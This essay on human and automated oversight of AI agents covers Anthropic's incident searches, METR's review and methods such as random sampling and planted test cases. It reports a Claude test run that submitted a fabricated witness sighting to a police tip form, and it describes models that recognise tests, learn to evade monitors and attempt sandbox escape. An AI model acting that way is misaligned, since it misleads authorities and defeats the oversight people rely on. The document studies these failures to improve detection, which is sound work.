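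Anthropic wanted to disclose such incidents quickly, so it had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have been online. They found three. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found a set that the search had missed. Claude had been online in those tests too, and the set contained a fourth incident, from January.

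The gap came to light while people were preparing files for METR, a task unrelated to the search. They had to handle the material to find it, but they didn't have to suspect that the search had failed. The blood-sugar error came to light in a similar way, when a laboratory technician visited the unit on another errand.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those, which would take one person about 77 working years at a minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

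It is reassuring that the wider search found all four known incidents, but four is a small number to test it on. A search that caught only three-quarters of incidents would still find all four about a third of the time:

0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

A clean result also applies only to what the search was designed to find. The wider search targeted unauthorised access to other people's systems, so it could have missed an agent that sent a false statement through a public form, which requires no such access.

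### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent such a statement during an automated test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

The model filled in and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message from Anthropic's report. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

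The test's instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out forms in general, so a monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions could have found nothing clearly wrong. A summary stating that the agent had "completed a contact form on a public web page" would have been accurate. The best sign in the transcript that the model had made up the sighting was that the message mentioned a description, but the page didn't contain one. A reader would have needed both the message and the page to notice this.

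According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam label kept a false lead out of the investigation, but it also meant that no detective read the message and wondered who had sent it.

Two days later Anthropic made the incident public in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on cases it had identified in its own tests and everyday use. So the police had to rely on Anthropic, whose model had sent the tip, to tell them about it.

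The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay was 81 days by Fortune's dates, which don't show how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and how much it then spent checking and reporting it. Better monitoring would shorten only the time before anyone noticed.

The incident shows that an agent can do something any reader would find shocking, using steps that look routine. It can't be counted as a failure of the system that produces 100,000 flags a week, because that figure describes an internal platform and the tip came from an automated test. The risk report has a separate part on monitoring during training and evaluations.

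Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. That seems fair for the tip, since nobody acted on it, though that outcome depended on the spam label. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". The company was probably not confident that its monitoring already did so.

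### METR's review

Later in October, METR published an outside opinion on Anthropic's safeguards, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assesses the company's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend (misalignment).

Their best guess is that the claim is right, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

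Anthropic also relies more on its confidence in the models than on its safeguards. In its risk report, it argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely, but that if it did exist, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to avert a catastrophe. METR and Anthropic therefore disagree more about how much one can conclude about the models than about how much the safeguards can do.

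METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version leaves out. Those examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could have come away with too favourable a view.

The reviewers also worked from second-hand evidence, judging a system that filters and summarises transcripts solely from Anthropic's internal report. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and they did not have the wider access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

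Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for pre-release models for several weeks while it built a new classifier for them. It has also expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its strongest agents. These changes close gaps in automated monitoring, but they will also produce more flags. If people keep reviewing about 50 transcripts a week, they will see a smaller share of those flags.

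## Designing scalable oversight so that people can still notice the unexpected

Before a company pays for better ways to help reviewers notice trouble in AI agents' work, it should ask whether people can learn to notice it at all. According to Kahneman and Klein, that depends on whether the work offers valid cues and a real chance to learn them. They cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found genuine expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors, who are skilled at some parts of their work but not others, were on both lists.

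*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) applies the same two conditions to experts who evaluate AI and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that medical diagnosis, legal reasoning and even intelligence analysis include important tasks that may meet both conditions. That seems right for errors about the subject. A doctor can check an AI's diagnosis using cues learned from patients, just as programmers who knew more Python fixed more of the silent defects. But noticing that an agent has skipped a step without reporting it is a different skill, which medical training doesn't teach.

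Transcripts contain some valid cues to an agent's conduct, such as a long run of failures on one test that suddenly stops, or a tip to the police that includes a description nobody gave. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds that cues must be accessible, observable and timely, and that people must be able to tell them apart. A finished transcript can meet all of these requirements except timeliness. Unlike a nurse watching a baby, though, the reviewer can go back over the evidence.

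Good behaviour in a test is a much weaker cue. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests also recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. A clean test result therefore shouldn't much reassure a person reading everyday transcripts, though the tests' failure doesn't show that the person would fail too.

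### Cues that change with the model

Firefighters can rely on what they learn about smoke for a whole career, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Suppose reviewers learn that one model writes unusually long explanations when it has cut corners. The next model may write only two sentences when it does the same. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters whose experience in other buildings did not apply to a skyscraper because its structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

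Cues that depend on the task probably stay useful longer than cues that depend on a model's habits. A deleted test or an unsupported claim matters whichever model is responsible. A company could check this by giving experienced reviewers transcripts from a new model that contain known problems, and measuring how far their hit rate falls.

Training can also remove the cues that reveal a problem. Developers train models partly by rewarding some outputs over others, so if a monitor's flags lower the reward, a model can learn to avoid what the monitor detects and keep the underlying behaviour. Anthropic, for example, has built a classifier that detects a model's attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If those alerts also lowered the model's reward in training, the model might learn to try escapes that the classifier doesn't recognise.

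The same can happen to a model's written reasoning if the reasoning affects the reward. According to a report published on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed that reasoning had accidentally leaked into the reward calculations for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in at least 2.7% of training episodes, and it aims to get this below 0.1%. A reviewer can't tell from a transcript whether training has taught a model to leave things out of its reasoning, though the leak doesn't prove that either model learned to do this.

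A company that uses a cue only to audit its models can trust the cue for longer, but gives up a direct way to train out the bad behaviour.

### Finding out what one missed

The second condition is harder to meet, because reviewers seldom get the quick corrections that forecasters get. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for settings like this, where people learn the wrong intuitions from experience.

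Overseers sometimes learn what they missed, but often late or by chance, as Anthropic did with the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents. A follow-up letter from US Rep. Casar's office asked whether the company could affirm that the first three were the only ones. Webull describes another case, in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and their operators didn't know until a manual review three days later.

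Old transcripts can make up for some of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, review every message people sent in the affected period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attack a model to test it, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

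The company could check only because it still had the raw transcripts. Reading the random 30 helped confirm that those chats were exercises. Someone would have to read a sample of the chats Sonnet didn't flag to find out what it had missed.

People can therefore probably learn to notice some kinds of trouble in agents' work, but they won't learn it from ordinary reviewing, because they so rarely find out when they were wrong. Although a company can't do much about how quickly models change, it can do a lot to improve the feedback reviewers get.

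### Assistants that look for failures

One response is to build AI systems that are better than people at oversight, even if they are better at nothing else. The research organisation Transluce takes this approach. Schwettmann (2025) argues in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that oversight can keep pace with AI if developers train specialised agents on vast amounts of safety-relevant data.

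The approach relies on many failures being hard to find but fairly easy to recognise. It might take thousands of attempts to find a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware, but anyone with the right skills can check the result. An automatic judge can then score what a search agent tries, so the agent can learn from far more attempts than people could rate.

Transluce's tool Docent turns a loose description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), into detailed rules for deciding whether a transcript shows it. Investigator agents then look for situations that bring the behaviour out. When one agent played an anxious, depressed user, the AI model Qwen advised the user to injure themselves. An agent searching for such rare behaviour almost never succeeds and so has little to learn from, which is why Transluce also devised a smoother reward.

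Schwettmann takes a principle from Richard Cook's work on complex systems, that "failure free operations require intimate contact with failure." Intensive care nurses get that contact as part of their job, but people who review a usually reliable agent don't. Investigator agents could supply realistic failures for these reviewers to learn from.

A search of this kind can show that a behaviour happens, but not how often. Schwettmann says that estimating frequency requires data from real users or realistic simulations of them. The larger problem for noticing the unexpected is that the search starts with a behaviour somebody has described, so it may find a surprising example of sycophancy but won't find a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

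Some of the worst failures may also be hard to recognise. If an agent cheats in a way that fools expert programmers, those programmers can't easily confirm an assistant's report of the cheating. They would have to trust the assistant, so they would still be relying on an AI they can't easily check.

### People and AI with different blind spots

Jain and colleagues found that their fact-checkers did best on doubtful sentences when they saw only the AI's evidence. The researchers start from the idea that people and AI make different mistakes, so each should handle the cases where it is stronger. They call this "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean just covering more cases.

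A broader test has gone less well. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question, and the study used the most common answer. Jain is also a senior author.

Without help, people got 62.5% right and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. People were right on 12.7% of all the questions while Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score

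65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

The two AI models' mistakes also overlapped more with each other than with people's, so a person's second opinion on an AI's answer adds more than another model's.

Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split up the question, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

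| | Possible answers from Sonnet | Question split by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% → 81.2% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy, but people corrected about 40% fewer of its mistakes. With both kinds of help, they recognised fewer unsafe plans and cleared more safe ones, so at least part of the change may be that they needed stronger evidence before calling a plan unsafe. Gemini also left people little to do, filling in 96% of the parts on one set of questions.

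Software for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's didn't help either. Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups, and even the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Some of the people's correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which no rule can identify in advance.

These results don't refute Jain and colleagues, because neither kind of help was the plain evidence that had worked for their fact-checkers. Shi and colleagues also picked tasks that were difficult for AI, and their comparison of helped and unhelped people wasn't a randomised experiment. But the results fit a warning in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a person "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. People and AI may well have different blind spots, but help from an AI assistant can make those blind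 spots more alike.

### More scrutiny for each hour

The online post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* focuses on how long people need to understand what an AI does, more than on whether they can understand it. In the main case it considers, a person could understand any one action given enough time, but the AI takes far too many actions for people to study each one that closely. A good method gives better oversight for the same hours of human work, or equally good oversight for fewer hours.

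According to the post, some actions could be too subtle to check even with a project's entire budget, but this is implausible for the first really powerful systems, which may not be much smarter than people. The more likely danger is that someone could understand an action if given a day, but the company can spare only ten seconds to check it.

If 100 reviewers each divided a 40-hour week equally among 50 million transcripts, the low estimate for Anthropic's main internal platform, each transcript would get less than a third of a second. A radiologist can learn something from a mammogram in that time, but nobody can follow 212 steps. Reviewers therefore have to skip most transcripts to spend an hour on each of a few.

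The post also distinguishes throughput (how many reviews people complete) from latency (how long each result takes to arrive). Hiring more reviewers increases throughput but does little for an agent that has to wait two hours for permission to run a command. If more capable models turn out to learn from fewer examples, developers might do better to train them on a small number of slow, expert judgements than on many quick ones. Experts would then have time to look properly, which would help them notice the unexpected.

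The value of an hour of review is hard to measure. A reviewer who spends the hour reading six ordinary transcripts may find no problems but still learn what ordinary transcripts look like. A manager who counts decisions per hour would cut this reading first, because a reviewer could clear 30 flags in the same time. To know whether that was a mistake, the manager would need to know how many problems the reviewers miss.

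### Reading 300 transcripts at random

The simplest way to look for problems that nobody has defined is to read raw transcripts at random. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion p of transcripts, the chance that n random ones include at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A reader can still miss a case that is in front of them. If they recognise a proportion r of the cases they see, r × p replaces p in the formula. In the last column, r is 0.5.

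| How common the behaviour is | Chance that 300 transcripts include it | Chance that the reader notices it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% |

Reading 300 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which is a small amount of staff time for a large company. For finding common problems, this is well worth the effort. It requires no monitor or list of known harms, and the readers also learn what agents normally do.

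Random sampling is nearly useless for rare problems. The first three cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic came from 141,006 runs, a rate of about 0.002%. At that rate, reviewers would need to read about 141,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, which would take one person nearly 12 years. Even if reviewers miss nothing, finding no problems in 300 transcripts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. With 50 million transcripts a week, that would be half a million problem transcripts every week.

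Repetition helps if the problem persists. Someone who read 300 random transcripts every week for a year would have a 79% chance of being shown, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of runs. Sampling where surprises are more likely also helps. Suppose a behaviour affects 0.01% of all runs but 1% of runs that use a newly added tool. A random sample of 300 transcripts from that tool's runs has a 95% chance of including it, compared with 3% for a sample of the same size from all runs. Reviewers can choose these runs because the tool is new, without knowing what might go wrong with it.

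### Links, first impressions and practice

Most reviewers will still spend most of their time reading summaries. Linking each claim in a summary to the step it is based on lets reviewers check the claim quickly, and the links take little work to add once the software exists. Evidence helps people who use it, as the fact-checkers did, but some people who judged a web agent's answers felt reassured by screenshots they never opened.

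Links also can't reveal an omission, because an omitted step has no sentence in the summary to link to it. Software could partly fix this by marking the steps that no sentence refers to. If a summary of 212 steps links to 20 of them, a reviewer could glance through the other 192 and might see the deleted test. This is only a suggestion, and reviewers could easily start to ignore a long list of routine steps.

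Reviewers could also form their own view before they see the machine's assessment. Kahneman and Klein give an example of why the order could matter. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 later estimate a much higher average than people first asked about $30,000. The expected gap is about $35,000, half the difference between the two starting figures. People confidently deny that the first number affected them.

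Jain and colleagues cite research in which making an initial decision before seeing an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Other results give this approach weaker support, since the radiologists and analysts who formed a view first often abandoned it when the AI's output contradicted it. The approach also takes a lot of work if reviewers have to go through the whole case before seeing the advice.

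A quicker version might keep much of the benefit. Before opening the summary, a reviewer could spend half a minute writing down what the run should contain, such as which files the agent would need to change and which tests it ought to run, and then compare the summary with those expectations. The reviewer wouldn't need to solve the whole task but would need to know the subject. This approach still needs to be tested in an experiment.

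Finally, regular unaided practice is meant to preserve the skill that all of this depends on. Forecasters in Winnipeg improved after a week or two without their models, though studies of endoscopists are mixed on whether skill fades in the first place. Reading random raw transcripts would count as practice, but a reviewer who reads 300 and finds nothing doesn't know whether there was anything to find. Practice therefore works much better if somebody knows what the transcripts contain.

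### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have dealt with this problem for years, because a security officer may never see a real bomb. Many use threat image projection, software that inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the officer presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. Employers can measure what share of the fakes officers catch, and threats appear often enough to counter some of the prevalence effect.

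Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined four years of results from a European airport, covering almost 1.2 million fake threats and 728 officers. The software added a fake to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who were better at spotting the fakes were also more likely to find the real items, so scores on the fakes are a useful measure of performance.

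However, hit rates on fakes overstate how much officers catch, because officers found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the fakes. Their hit rate on fakes also rose over the four years, perhaps because they improved, got to know the images, or both. As scores approached the maximum, it became harder to tell good officers from weaker ones. In the first six months, 93 fakes per officer were enough for a basic level of reliability, at which 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers. In the last six months, it took 189 fakes per officer to reach that level.

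Buser and colleagues also warn that officers who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat. That habit would also be dangerous for someone reviewing AI agents.

Covert tests avoid the artificial images, but officers may still realise they are being tested. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, compared results when local airport staff and headquarters staff tested the same scenarios. Checkpoint officers did better in the local tests. The difference exceeded the Transportation Security Administration's own limit for considering the results trustworthy. At one airport, the official in charge of testing was standing at the checkpoint. At another, an officer said they often recognised the tests because the staff always used the same bag.

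The agency's page *Covert Testing* describes how testers devise new, harder tests once officers consistently find the old ones. People who review AI transcripts would probably learn to spot planted transcripts too, especially if one person wrote all the planted ones.

Weaknesses can also go unfixed after tests find them. From 2015, the agency's inspection office submitted nine vulnerabilities found through covert tests to a new process for resolving them. By September 2018 the process had formally resolved none, and deciding which office was responsible had sometimes taken up to seven months. GAO later reported that the process now had deadlines. In 2016 GAO had also told the agency to collect complete results from its projected images and analyse them nationally, so the agency had for some time been running tests without learning all it could from them.

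### Planting failures among agents' transcripts

AI companies already plant test cases, but mostly to test their monitors. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic write transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, then check whether a monitor flags them. Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but not how many get past the later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything its employees had flagged independently. As GovAI points out, this means little if the employees catch only obvious cases.

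GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that companies publish the share of planted transcripts that reach human reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. This would show whether the filter removed a problem or a reviewer missed it. Companies should also plant harmless transcripts that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer who escalates everything would get a perfect score.

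The small number of human reviews makes this slow. If planted cases made up 2.9% of 50 transcripts a week, as they did of bags at the airport, it would take about 69 weeks to collect 100 results for the whole team. At 10%, it would take 20 weeks. Even with 100 results, a hit rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. To measure how well its people notice trouble, a company therefore has to have them review more than 50 transcripts a week or accept that a good part of their reading will be tests.

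Planted cases also contain only problems that somebody has imagined. Real incidents make good material for these cases because they include details that few people would invent, such as an agent describing a witness sighting to the police. Investigator agents could produce more cases. Someone outside the review team should choose the cases and change them often.

| Measure | What it is good for | Main weakness | Main cost |
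|---|---|---|---|
| Random raw transcripts | Common problems, including undefined ones | Almost never includes rare ones | 50 hours per 300 transcripts |
| Links to sources | Claims the record doesn't support | Omissions, and links nobody opens | Building the software |
| Own view first | Noticing what is missing | People often give up their view | Extra time on every case |
| Unaided practice | Keeping skills and measuring their loss | Teaches little without known answers | Staff time |
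| Planted cases | Feedback, and measuring what people miss | Only covers problems someone imagined | Realistic, secret, frequently changed cases |

Planted cases should come first because companies can use them to test whether the other measures work. For example, a company could plant the same failures behind summaries with and without links, and keep the links only if reviewers caught more failures with them. Random reading should come next, concentrated on new models and tools, because it is the only measure here that regularly has people read transcripts nobody had a reason to choose.

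A rare problem that nobody has imagined could still get past all five. The best chance of catching it may be a wide automated search whose instructions include flagging anything strange, followed by a person with the time to read the transcript and the authority to stop the agent.
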